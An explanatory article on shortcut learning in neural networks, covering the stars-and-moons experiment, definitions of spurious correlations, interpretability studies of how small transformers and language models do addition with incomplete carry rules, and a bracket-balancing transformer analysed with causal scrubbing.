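# Shortcut and proxy learning in neural networks: how a model can reach high accuracy through a flawed internal rule

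## What it means for a network to learn the wrong rule

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers collect examples with the correct answers, called labels, and run an optimisation procedure that gradually changes the weights until the network's answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting mapping from inputs to answers, which is called the network's decision rule. The intended rule is the mapping its designers wanted it to learn. Training compares only answers, so the two rules can differ a good deal and still agree on almost every example that anyone checks. Researchers call the result shortcut learning and have found it in image classifiers, medical systems, language models and game-playing programs.

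### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 4,000 images, half showing a star and half a moon, each on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network was a plain one with three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. It reached 100% accuracy on these images and easily classified new ones with the same layout. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The network had learned to use the shape's position on the canvas instead of learning to tell a star from a moon.

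The training distribution is the process that produces the training examples, including how often it produces each kind. Here, the process picks a star or a moon with equal chance and places it at random in one of that shape's two quarters. A same-distribution test (an "i.i.d. test" in the literature) uses new examples from the same process. A shifted, or "out-of-distribution", test uses examples from a different process that weakens, removes or reverses the link between some feature and the label. For example, randomising the positions removed the link between position and shape.

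Position served as a proxy, a feature that usually goes with the right answer and that the network uses instead of what determines that answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual test data but differs from the intended rule and fails on inputs where the two rules disagree. The 51.0% figure is about what a rule based only on position should score, since roughly half of randomly placed stars land in a "star" quarter.

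The effect is often named after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) applied the name to image classifiers and Atari-playing programs.

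### A taxonomy of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Within it is the set of rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of these are overfitted, meaning that they fail on new examples from the same distribution. The rules that also work on such examples form a smaller set, which contains both shortcuts and the intended rule. Only the intended rule still works when the test data change in ways that don't affect the right answer.

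Five possible rules for the star-and-moon task show how the sets differ. The entries follow from how each rule works; the position rule is the only one the researchers found a network using.

| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | half right | half right | half right | half right |
| Look the image up in a memorised list | all right | about half | about half | about half |
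| Go by the quarter of the canvas | all right | all right | about half | all right |
| Count the white pixels (moons are smaller) | all right | all right | all right | unreliable |
| Go by the shape | all right | all right | all right | all right |

The last three rules are indistinguishable in the first two columns. Each shifted test exposes only the rules that depend on what it varies, so counting white pixels works just as well when the shapes are placed at random. The researchers also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, on the same 4,000 images. This network averaged the filters' outputs over the whole canvas before answering, so it could make little use of position, and it scored 100% on the randomly placed shapes. That result rules out the position rule but doesn't show that the network uses shape, because counting white pixels would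 have scored just as well.

### Error and accuracy

Write h for the learned rule and g for the intended rule. The disagreement region D is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. If the labels follow the intended rule without mistakes, then

error of h = P(h(x) ≠ g(x)) = P(x ∈ D).

The error is the probability that an input falls in the region where the learned rule gives the wrong answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the general version as an expected loss, the average penalty over inputs drawn from a given distribution. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss reduces to the formula above.

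The region D, where the two rules disagree, depends only on the rules. The probability P depends on how the inputs are produced, so a network with the same weights can have very different errors on different input distributions. For the position rule, D contains every star in a moon quarter and every moon in a star quarter. The training distribution never produces such an image, so the error there is zero. If the shapes are placed at random, about half the images fall in D, and the error is about one half.

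Aggregate accuracy, the share of all test examples that the network answers correctly, also splits into parts. If every input belongs to exactly one group,

aggregate accuracy = Σ (share of group) × (accuracy on group),

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a network is right on 99% of a group that makes up 95% of the inputs, and on 40% of the other 5%. Its aggregate accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9405 + 0.0200 = 0.9605, or about 96%. A network that is right on 96% of both groups would get the same overall score. Of the first network's errors, about three quarters come from the small group, and if the two groups became equally common its accuracy would drop to 69.5%.

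In this worked example, the disagreement region is rare in the test data but present, so splitting the test by group reveals the 40%, although a small test set may miss a very rare group by chance. In the stars and moons example, the usual test contains no images from the region. A million more images from the same process would not include a star in the top left quarter, so no way of splitting them would reveal the wrong rule. Detecting it requires making the missing images or examining the network's internal workings.

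A high score on a large test set drawn from the training distribution bounds the learned rule's error rate on inputs from that distribution. That bound is enough for some uses, but it doesn't cover inputs that the distribution never produces.

### Which correlations are spurious?

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. The link between quarter and shape is an example. The definition depends on what the designers intended, which nobody could work out from the 4,000 images alone. If they had wanted to detect which quarter was occupied, the fully connected network would have been a success.

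*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, builds this dependence into its formal definition. Each task has a set of relevant input features, and any correlation between another input feature and the target is spurious, even a correlation of exactly one. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to judge by the bird, but if the task is to judge by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as that between water birds and water, from those that data collection introduced. If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the photographs of water birds, it would predict the label in that dataset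 but not elsewhere.

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal because it arose by chance or because a third variable causes both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation does not carry over to new data; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that relying on it is harmful, as with gender or race; and in 18%, that a person would not use such a cue. Some papers gave several reasons, so the shares overlap.

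A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the link between the height of the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase causes both, so a statistician would call the link spurious, yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do fairly well. Human-likeness is an awkward standard for a diagnostic system that its developers hope will outperform doctors. The most popular sense, generalisation to new data, is incomplete until someone specifies which new data, since any correlation fails in some conceivable world. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, narrow the term to correlations that tend to change when real-world data shift. This definition is easier to use, but someone must still decide which shifts matter.

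Researchers have not settled the matter with formal definitions either. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. Under this definition, the field's standard toy example, the stars and moons, contains no spurious feature, because shape already determines the label completely and position adds nothing to it even in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the research community still lacks a unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature.

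### Is the network at fault?

If a rule fits every example that the designers supplied, it seems odd to call it a mistake by the network. Geirhos and colleagues concede this for their toy case, where a network cannot infer from the training images that it was meant to use shape. Sometimes using the unwanted feature even improves accuracy on the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs do not contain, so the most accurate possible rule for those photographs has to use the ink. A training method designed only to maximize accuracy on such data would be working correctly if it produced that rule.

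In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues extended this defence to adversarial examples, which had looked like a plain defect. These are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, often invisibly to a person, to change a network's answer. The researchers traced them to patterns in ordinary datasets that are "highly predictive, yet brittle", and attributed the problem to a mismatch between the human notion of robustness and the geometry of the data. As the philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts, networks trained only on adversarial images classified new natural images well, and removing the brittle patterns from the training data made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate. These results make the patterns hard to dismiss as noise. The defence does not cover every case,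 however, because *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples make no direct use of such patterns and look like blind spots of one particular set of weights.

One argument for blaming the learner is that the data usually permit the intended rule too. The two networks in the toy experiment were trained on identical images, but only one learned the position rule. People differ from both networks. In the experiments of *Feature blindness*, participants relied on shape or overall colour and could not learn to sort objects by the location of a patch, even after the experimenters had pointed out that feature. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks on the same data and varied only the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary starting weights. They found that the networks could match on the usual test and still diverge on tests built to probe particular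 weaknesses, a difference the data cannot explain.

The best evidence that the fault lies with the learner comes from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), because the training data contained counterexamples to the shortcut. Each input was a list of 300 numbers. One number equalled the label, another was a cue, ten times larger, that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. A linear model with standard training got all 1,000 training examples right but scored below 40% on a reversed test, where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time where the cue agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The group formula gives 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 36% on the reversed test, and about 84% on a test with the original frequencies.

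Puli and colleagues explain this in terms of margins. An example's margin is how far the model's answer lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Standard training on such data moves toward the smallest weights that give every training example at least a fixed margin. Because the cue is large, a small weight on it is enough for the 90% of examples it classifies correctly. The model then fits the remaining 100 or so examples using chance patterns in their noise, which do not recur in new data. They proved for a linear setting of this kind that a model with equal margins on all examples must rely on the perfect feature alone. In their vision and language tests, loss functions that push toward equal margins reduced shortcut learning. Other researchers place more emphasis on simplicity bias, a tendency of standard training to rely on the feature that needs the simplest decision boundary.

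Whether the network is at fault depends on whether its training data included inputs on which the learned and intended rules disagree. The stars and moons data had no such inputs, so the network had no evidence against its rule, and the people who chose the images and the architecture are responsible. Puli's model had about 100 such examples, but standard training used the noise to fit them instead of correcting the rule. That can fairly be called a fault, though more of the training method than of the finished network.

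## Adding numbers: a network that loses some carries

Addition is useful for studying learned rules because a short program can compute any sum correctly and the hard cases are easy to list. When the two digits in a column sum to nine, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, so a carry can travel through a run of such columns. In 99999 + 00001, for example, the carry from the units column changes every digit to its left.

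In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small transformer to add two five-digit numbers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, here single digits and symbols, in one or more layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and then a feed-forward network called an MLP processes the result at each position. This transformer had one layer with three heads. It was trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums and still did well on new ones, which it could not have answered from memory.

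The network wrote its answers starting with the highest digit, whereas people who add on paper start with the units. It therefore had to produce the first digit immediately after the equals sign, even though that digit can depend on every column.

### How the network computes a middle digit

Write s₀ for the sum of the two digits in the units column, s₁ for the tens, s₂ for the hundreds and s₃ for the thousands. According to Quirke and Barez, the network computes the thousands digit of the answer as

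thousands digit = (s₃ + [s₂ ≥ 10] + [s₂ = 9 and s₁ ≥ 10]) mod 10.

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The term s₃ adds the column's own digits. The bracket [s₂ ≥ 10] adds a carry if the hundreds column produces one by itself. The longer bracket adds a carry if the hundreds column sums to nine and receives a carry from the tens. The hundreds digit of the answer follows the same formula, shifted one column to the right.

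One head attends to the two thousands digits and gives the last digit of their sum, which has 10 possible values. Another indicates whether the hundreds digits sum to ten or more, exactly nine, or less than nine. A third indicates whether the tens column produces a carry. These outputs have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP stores the correct answer digit for each.

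Much of their evidence comes from ablation, which means replacing the output of one part of a network with an average or random value to see what that part contributed. They measured the effect on the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right digit a lower probability. Ablating the head that adds the column's own digits raised the average loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. An appendix gives different figures, including a loss of 4.7 after ablating the critical head, but a single head still accounts for nearly all the increase.

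Quirke and Barez also ablated the calculation one position at a time. Nothing the network computed before the equals sign mattered much. Six steps from the equals sign onwards were important, and disabling the heads at any one of them mostly spoiled only the answer digit the network was about to write.

The ablation evidence on carries is weaker. For the thousands digit, removing the head that reads the thousands column did the most harm, removing the hundreds head did less, and removing the tens head did little. This order fits the formula, since the tens column seldom affects the thousands digit, but removing a head that did nothing would also cause little harm. The researchers got stronger evidence from a successful prediction. Their analysis implied that the network would get a rare type of sum wrong, and when they tried such sums, its loss was high.

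Quirke and Barez did not test whether the MLP really works as a table with 60 entries. They also did not work out how the network computes the two highest digits of the answer, which it handles somewhat differently from the middle ones.

### A carry through two nines

The network can add 45 and 55, where the carry from the units column passes through one column whose digits add up to nine, but it can't reliably add 445 and 555, where the carry has to pass through two such columns. The table shows the formula applied to the second sum, whose correct answer is 1000.

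| Answer digit | Sum of its own column | Next column to the right | Carry added by the formula | Formula's digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10, so it makes a carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9, with a 10 to its right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | 9, with another 9 to its right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the thousands digit, the formula checks whether the hundreds column sums to nine, which it does, and whether the tens column sums to ten or more, which it doesn't. The tens column still passes on a carry because it receives one from the units, but the formula doesn't check the units for this digit.

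Quirke and Barez found the same weakness when they trained another one-layer network with a different random seed, a different optimisation method and a slightly different answer format. This network could also carry through one nine but not through a longer run of nines.

### Why training favours the partial rule

Writing the highest digit first makes the task harder. If the network wrote the units first, it would never need to look more than one column back. When a column sums to nine, its answer digit is 0 if it received a carry and 9 if it did not, so the digit already written would show whether to carry into the next column. When the highest digit comes first, the lower answer digits have not been written yet, and the network has to work out the whole chain of carries at once.

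A single layer makes that difficult. Its attention reads the original tokens, so a carry worked out at one position is not available to any other. Three heads that each read one column can cover three columns, the same number the formula covers. But the number of heads doesn't fully explain the limit, because the researchers later gave one-layer networks four or five heads and the loss did not fall.

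The rarity of long carries also matters, because training reduces the average loss over all the examples, and a rule that improves more sums tends to reduce that average more. Quirke and Barez estimated that learning to add the digits of a column would cut the loss by about 50%, and that learning to pass carries through nines would cut it by about 5%. They assume that a network this small can't do everything accurately and so favours the common cases. Their training data already contained extra sums with long carries, added to speed up training, so a lack of examples can't be the only cause of the failure.

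### How often the rule fails

How much the missing carries reduce accuracy depends on how often such sums occur. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 10 sum to nine and 45 sum to ten or more, so if every digit is equally likely, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.45. An idealised rule that passes carries through one column that sums to nine, but not two, fails whenever a column that sums to ten or more has two such columns directly to its left. The probability of this pattern at any given place is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045.

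In a five-digit sum the pattern can start in the units, tens or hundreds column. It can't start in two of them at once, because one start would need a nine in a column where the other needs ten or more. The probabilities therefore add up:

3 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

The idealised rule would score 98.65% on random five-digit sums, so the disagreement region makes up only 1.35% of the same-distribution test.

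In a 15-digit sum the pattern can start in 13 places, and 13 × 0.0045 is 5.85%. A sum can contain two failures, and counting such sums only once lowers the error rate to about 5.7%. This is about four times the rate for five-digit sums, although the rule is the same.

These figures are idealised, but a measured result comes close. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer network, and the paper's own one-layer model got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, or 1.26%. The paper doesn't state whether the test sums were uniformly random, so the match may be partly luck.

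The idealised rule also differs from the real network in some details. For 555 + 446, which equals 1001, the rule gives 0001, but the later paper reports the output 0901, which means the carry failed to pass through even one column that sums to nine. An even simpler rule, which checks only whether the next column sums to ten or more, would produce 0901, but it would also get 45 + 55 wrong and fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums. The original network's final training loss was also highest on the tens digit, which the idealised rule always gets right. The formula is best read as an approximation that explains most of the errors.

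### More long carries and more layers

To correct the failure, Quirke and colleagues enriched their training data with rare, difficult cases. They altered 60% of the examples and left the rest random. For addition, they changed some digits in one of the two numbers so that those columns summed to nine, which made long carries much more likely.

They did the same for subtraction, where an early model had answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were identical. They raised the share of such examples from the 0.0001% that occurs by chance with six-digit numbers to 0.6%. Adding examples this way works only on failures that somebody has already noticed or predicted.

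The researchers also made the networks deeper: most models had two layers, and some that both add and subtract had three or four. The researchers trained 46 models, varying the number of digits, the depth, the operation and the random seed, and tested each on a million questions. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than 10 errors each. The addition-only models in the table below all have three heads, and the first two share a random seed.

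| Digits | Layers | Training steps | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 30,000 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 60,000 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 80,000 | 10 |

The training data and the network's depth changed together, so the improvement can't be credited to the enriched data alone. When the researchers tried only increasing the share of hard sums, training went faster but the loss did not fall. Two layers with only two heads did not help either. The smallest network that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads. Depth therefore seems to have been necessary in these experiments, but they don't show whether it would have been enough, because the paper reports no two-layer network trained without the enriched data.

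The combination did not always succeed either. One 11-digit model that both added and subtracted still got 11,066 additions per million wrong, nearly as many as the one-layer network.

### The exact rule inside the accurate models

The accurate models use a rule that works for a run of nines of any length. It first sorts each column into one of three classes. A column that sums to ten or more produces a carry, and one that sums to eight or less does not. A column that sums to nine is uncertain (U), because whether it produces a carry depends on the columns to its right.

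The rule then combines neighbouring columns from left to right. If X is the result so far and Y is the class of the next column to the right, then

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens columns are both U, and combining them gives U. The units column sums to 11 and makes a carry, so combining it with that U gives a definite carry into the thousands. The rule can therefore determine that the first digit of the answer is 1 before any lower digit has appeared. Every chain ends in a definite answer because the units column receives no carry and so can't be uncertain. Quirke and colleagues wrote the rule as an ordinary program, and it completed a million additions without an error.

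To find this rule inside the models, the researchers searched for components that read the right digits at the right positions and ablated each candidate. All 27 accurate models that could add contained all the required parts, although the parts were in different heads in different models. In four models, the researchers also used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one sum into the network's processing of another. Changing only the carry that decided an answer digit changed that digit and no others.

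The researchers also tested whether these parts were enough to do the addition. In one five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components they had identified as useful and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 components chosen at random. With a harsher method, which used outputs from other sums instead of averages, it retained 62%, so the list of useful components may be incomplete. The researchers did not establish which head, if any, picks out the column that decides a long carry.

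Even the accurate models rely partly on a proxy. In those that both add and subtract, Quirke and colleagues found a component that acts on the first digit of the question. A subtraction is more likely to have a positive answer if its first digit is 8 or 9, and the models use this digit as a proxy for the answer's sign even though it is sometimes misleading. They do this alongside an almost exact calculation.

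### How large language models add

Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add this way. Their models have about 10 million weights and do only arithmetic, while a language model learns arithmetic from general text. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. Existing studies mostly examine models that answer without writing out any working.

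In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the result, at about 92. The other works like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The same lookup entry was active in other settings too, including a journal citation where the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry there with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Asking a model for its rule is evidently not a reliable way to find it, because when the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

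Other language models also appear to combine many partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the open-weight models Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the units inside the MLPs, were enough to account for most correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One, for example, is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely as answers. The right number gets support from many neurons at once, and no single neuron determines the result. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

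The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type and then asking questions that fitted that type's pattern. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on questions that did not fit the pattern. The models still answered most questions correctly, which is consistent with several types of neuron contributing to each answer.

Unlike the one-layer network's missing carries, Llama 3's errors don't follow from any simple property of the digits. The sums it got wrong had, on average, slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct number was a little weaker. The models treated each number up to some limit, such as 1,000 in Llama 3, as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which read digits separately might work differently.

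Models that do read digits separately show a failure much like the one-layer network's. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on sums of three-digit numbers. They propose that these models look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to nine, so looking one column ahead can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. In sets of 100 sums chosen to separate the possible cases, both models had trouble with the first digit when the tens column summed to nine and otherwise did well. Llama-3-8B, which reads digits in groups of three, showed the same weakness on six-digit sums. It did well when the hundreds column produced the carry into the next group, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the carry came from the tens and passed through a hundreds column that summed to nine.

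Baeumel and colleagues also argue that their rule predicts the models' overall accuracy. They calculate that a model that guesses whenever the next column sums to nine should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the measured figures ranged from 94.6% to 98.0%. But they treat the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Nine is the most common sum of two random digits, so a model following the rule would get about 95% right on random digits. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, so it probably does better than guessing in some of the cases where the next column sums to nine. The chosen test sets are stronger evidence for the rule than the match in overall accuracy. The researchers did not test larger models.

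A more recent study suggests that the limit may be one of precision instead of a fixed number of columns. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the language model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column with a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ:

Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the thousands digit of 445 + 555, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000, so the carry is 1. For 444 + 555, Φ is 0.999, so the carry is 0. A run of digit pairs that sum to nine puts Φ very close to a whole number, so a small error in estimating Φ can change the carry.

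Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the typical size of the noise, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The observed errors fitted this curve fairly well with σ at about 0.05. At that noise level, errors are very unlikely when Φ is near 1.5, but a value of exactly 1 gives an error about half the time. The model can't reliably distinguish 0.999 from 1.000, so it loses long carries even if information from distant columns reaches it.

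To find out which part of the calculation was failing, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal activity. The model got 86.3% of the answer digits right. Combining the probes' column sums with the true carries gave 96.0%, but combining the true column sums with the probes' carries gave only 90.5%, so the carry was the main source of error. Because probes can detect information that the model doesn't use, the researchers also altered the activity directly. Pushing it in the direction associated with a larger carry changed the digit that the model wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the carry had been close to the boundary.

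## Checking brackets: near-perfect on random strings, weak on chosen ones

The one-layer addition network failed because its rule left out a step. A network that checks brackets can fail even though its rule covers every case, because it computes the rule imprecisely.

The task is to decide whether a string of round brackets is balanced, meaning that each opening bracket pairs with its own later closing bracket and none is left over. A simple program can do this by keeping a running balance. It starts at zero and reads from left to right, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires the balance to end at zero, which means the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The depth test requires the balance never to fall below zero, which means every closing bracket has an earlier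 opening bracket to match.

Neither test is enough alone, as three strings from *Understanding models trained on small tasks* show. The page is part of arena-in-12-weeks, an online course based on the exercises of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research.

| String | Running balance | Count test | Depth test | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | pass | pass | yes |
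| `)(()()` | −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | pass | fail | no |
| `(()(()` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 | fail | pass | no |

### How the choice of test strings changes the score

Suppose that each of 40 brackets is open or closed with equal chance. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, or about 1.1 trillion. The number with 20 brackets of each kind is C(40, 20), the number of ways to choose 20 positions out of 40, and a standard result says that one in 21 of those is balanced. Therefore

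P(equal counts) = C(40, 20) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 12.54%

P(balanced) = 12.54% / 21 ≈ 0.60%.

A program that always answers "unbalanced" scores 99.4% on these strings. A program that applies only the count test, which is half of the definition, does worse. It is wrong whenever the counts are equal but the string is unbalanced, which happens 12.54 − 0.60 = 11.94% of the time, so it scores about 88.1%. The depth test, which is the other half, gets exactly the same score on its own, because the number of length-40 strings that never go below zero equals the number with equal counts.

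The order changes when the test strings come from a different distribution. The second row of the next table assumes that 26% of the strings are balanced and the rest are random unbalanced strings of length 40. The third row assumes that half are balanced and half are unbalanced but have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

| Test strings | Always "unbalanced" | Count test only | Depth test only | Both tests |
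|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 99.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 26% balanced, the rest random | 74.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Half balanced, half unbalanced with equal counts | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |

The count-only rule gives the wrong answer on about 131 billion strings, which make up 11.9%, 8.9% and 50% of the three tests. In the last row, every unbalanced string fails the depth test, so a program that never compares the counts gets a perfect score.

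### What the network computes

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a transformer on this task and used it as a test case in *Causal scrubbing*. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and it takes strings of up to 40 brackets. Every position can attend to every other, and the model gives its answer at a marker placed before the first bracket.

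About 92% of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, and the researchers had raised the share of balanced strings among these to about 26%. The rest included the empty string, strings of odd length and tricky strings that had fooled other models. The trained network classified 99.99% of the random strings correctly, far above the 74% it would get by always answering "unbalanced". It struggled on the tricky strings, although it had seen similar ones in training. The researchers give no score for the tricky strings and left them out of their analysis, partly because a model's behavior is easier to explain on tasks it does well. They caution that its answers on hard strings may need a somewhat different explanation.

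According to their analysis, the network works from right to left and uses proportions where the simple program uses a running balance. Write pᵢ for the share of open brackets among all the brackets from position i to the end. The network answers "balanced" if

p₁ = 0.5, and pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position i.

The first condition is the count test. The second is the depth test run from right to left. If the end of the string, over any length, has more opening brackets than closing ones, at least one opening bracket is never closed. The string `())(()` passes the first condition and fails the second.

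| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Running balance from the left | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of open brackets from here to the end | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The balance drops to −1 at position 3, and the proportion exceeds 0.5 at position 4, where the rest of the string begins.

One head in the first layer computes the proportions. At each position, it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones. An open bracket contributes a fixed pattern of activity, and a closed bracket nearly the opposite pattern. The head averages these contributions, so its output is roughly proportional to 2pᵢ − 1, which is zero when the two kinds are equally common and otherwise has a sign that depends on which kind is more common.

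The MLPs in the first two layers turn this quantity into yes-or-no signals. The signal at the first bracket shows whether the whole string passes the count test, and the signal at each position shows whether the depth condition holds there. Two later heads (the count heads) copy the count result to the marker. Another head in the last layer (the depth head) checks the whole string for depth failures and passes the result to the marker. The count heads also carry information about whether the first bracket is open.

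In practice, the roles of the last layer's count head and the depth head overlap. The researchers plotted each head's contribution to the answer and found that the count head pushed towards "unbalanced" for about half of the strings that failed only the depth test. A plot of 3,604 strings by arena-in-12-weeks, made with the trained network supplied for ARENA's exercises, shows a similar overlap.

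### A correct plan, carried out imprecisely

If each part performed its test exactly, the network would never make a mistake. A string that passes the count test has equal numbers of open and closed brackets, so wherever it is cut, any surplus of open brackets on the right must match an equal surplus of closed brackets on the left. Requiring pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position is therefore the same as requiring that the running balance never falls below zero. The check on the first bracket is redundant in this ideal version. If the first bracket is closed and the counts are equal, the remaining brackets include one more open than closed, so the string already fails the depth test at position 2.

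The trained head departs from the ideal in one way that the researchers worked out in detail. It pays some attention to brackets before the current position, so it reports a blend:

adjusted pᵢ = b × (open share before i) + (1 − b) × (open share from i on),

where b is the share of its attention that goes to the earlier brackets. The researchers proved that this blend still gives the right verdict on every string with equal counts, as long as b is smaller than the share of the string that lies before i, which it is in their network. If the counts are equal, the two sides can't both have more open brackets than closed ones, and the blend exceeds 0.5 exactly when the right-hand side does.

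However, the blend shrinks the signal. Take a 40-bracket string with 9 open brackets in its first half and 11 in its second. At position 21, the true proportion is 11/20 = 0.55. With a quarter of the attention on the first half, the head outputs 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525. This is half as far above the 0.5 threshold, so less noise is enough to push the value across it.

Some signals are small even without this effect. Changing one bracket in a balanced string of 40 moves the overall proportion only from 20/40 = 0.500 to 21/40 = 0.525. For the depth test, the smallest possible violation is one extra open bracket among the last m brackets, which gives

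p = 0.5 + 1/(2m).

The proportion is 0.67 when m = 3, as in `())(()`, and 0.513 when m = 39. A premature closing bracket near the left end therefore barely changes the quantity that the network uses to detect it. The signal is smallest when a string's only fault is a closing bracket in first place, which is the case the redundant check covers. This may be why training produced the check, though the researchers don't explain it.

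They noticed various irregularities in the head's attention and expected these to explain some of the network's errors. They did not trace particular errors to small differences in the proportion, so those differences remain a possible cause.

The mechanism suggests where to look for misclassified strings, and a bonus exercise listed by arena-in-12-weeks invites this kind of search. A promising candidate has equal numbers of open and close brackets, starts with an open bracket, and goes wrong only once, by one bracket, near the left end. The string `())(` followed by eighteen copies of `()` fits. It is the balanced string of twenty copies of `()` with the third and fourth brackets swapped. Its highest proportion of open brackets, counted from any position to the end of the string, is 19/37, or about 0.514.

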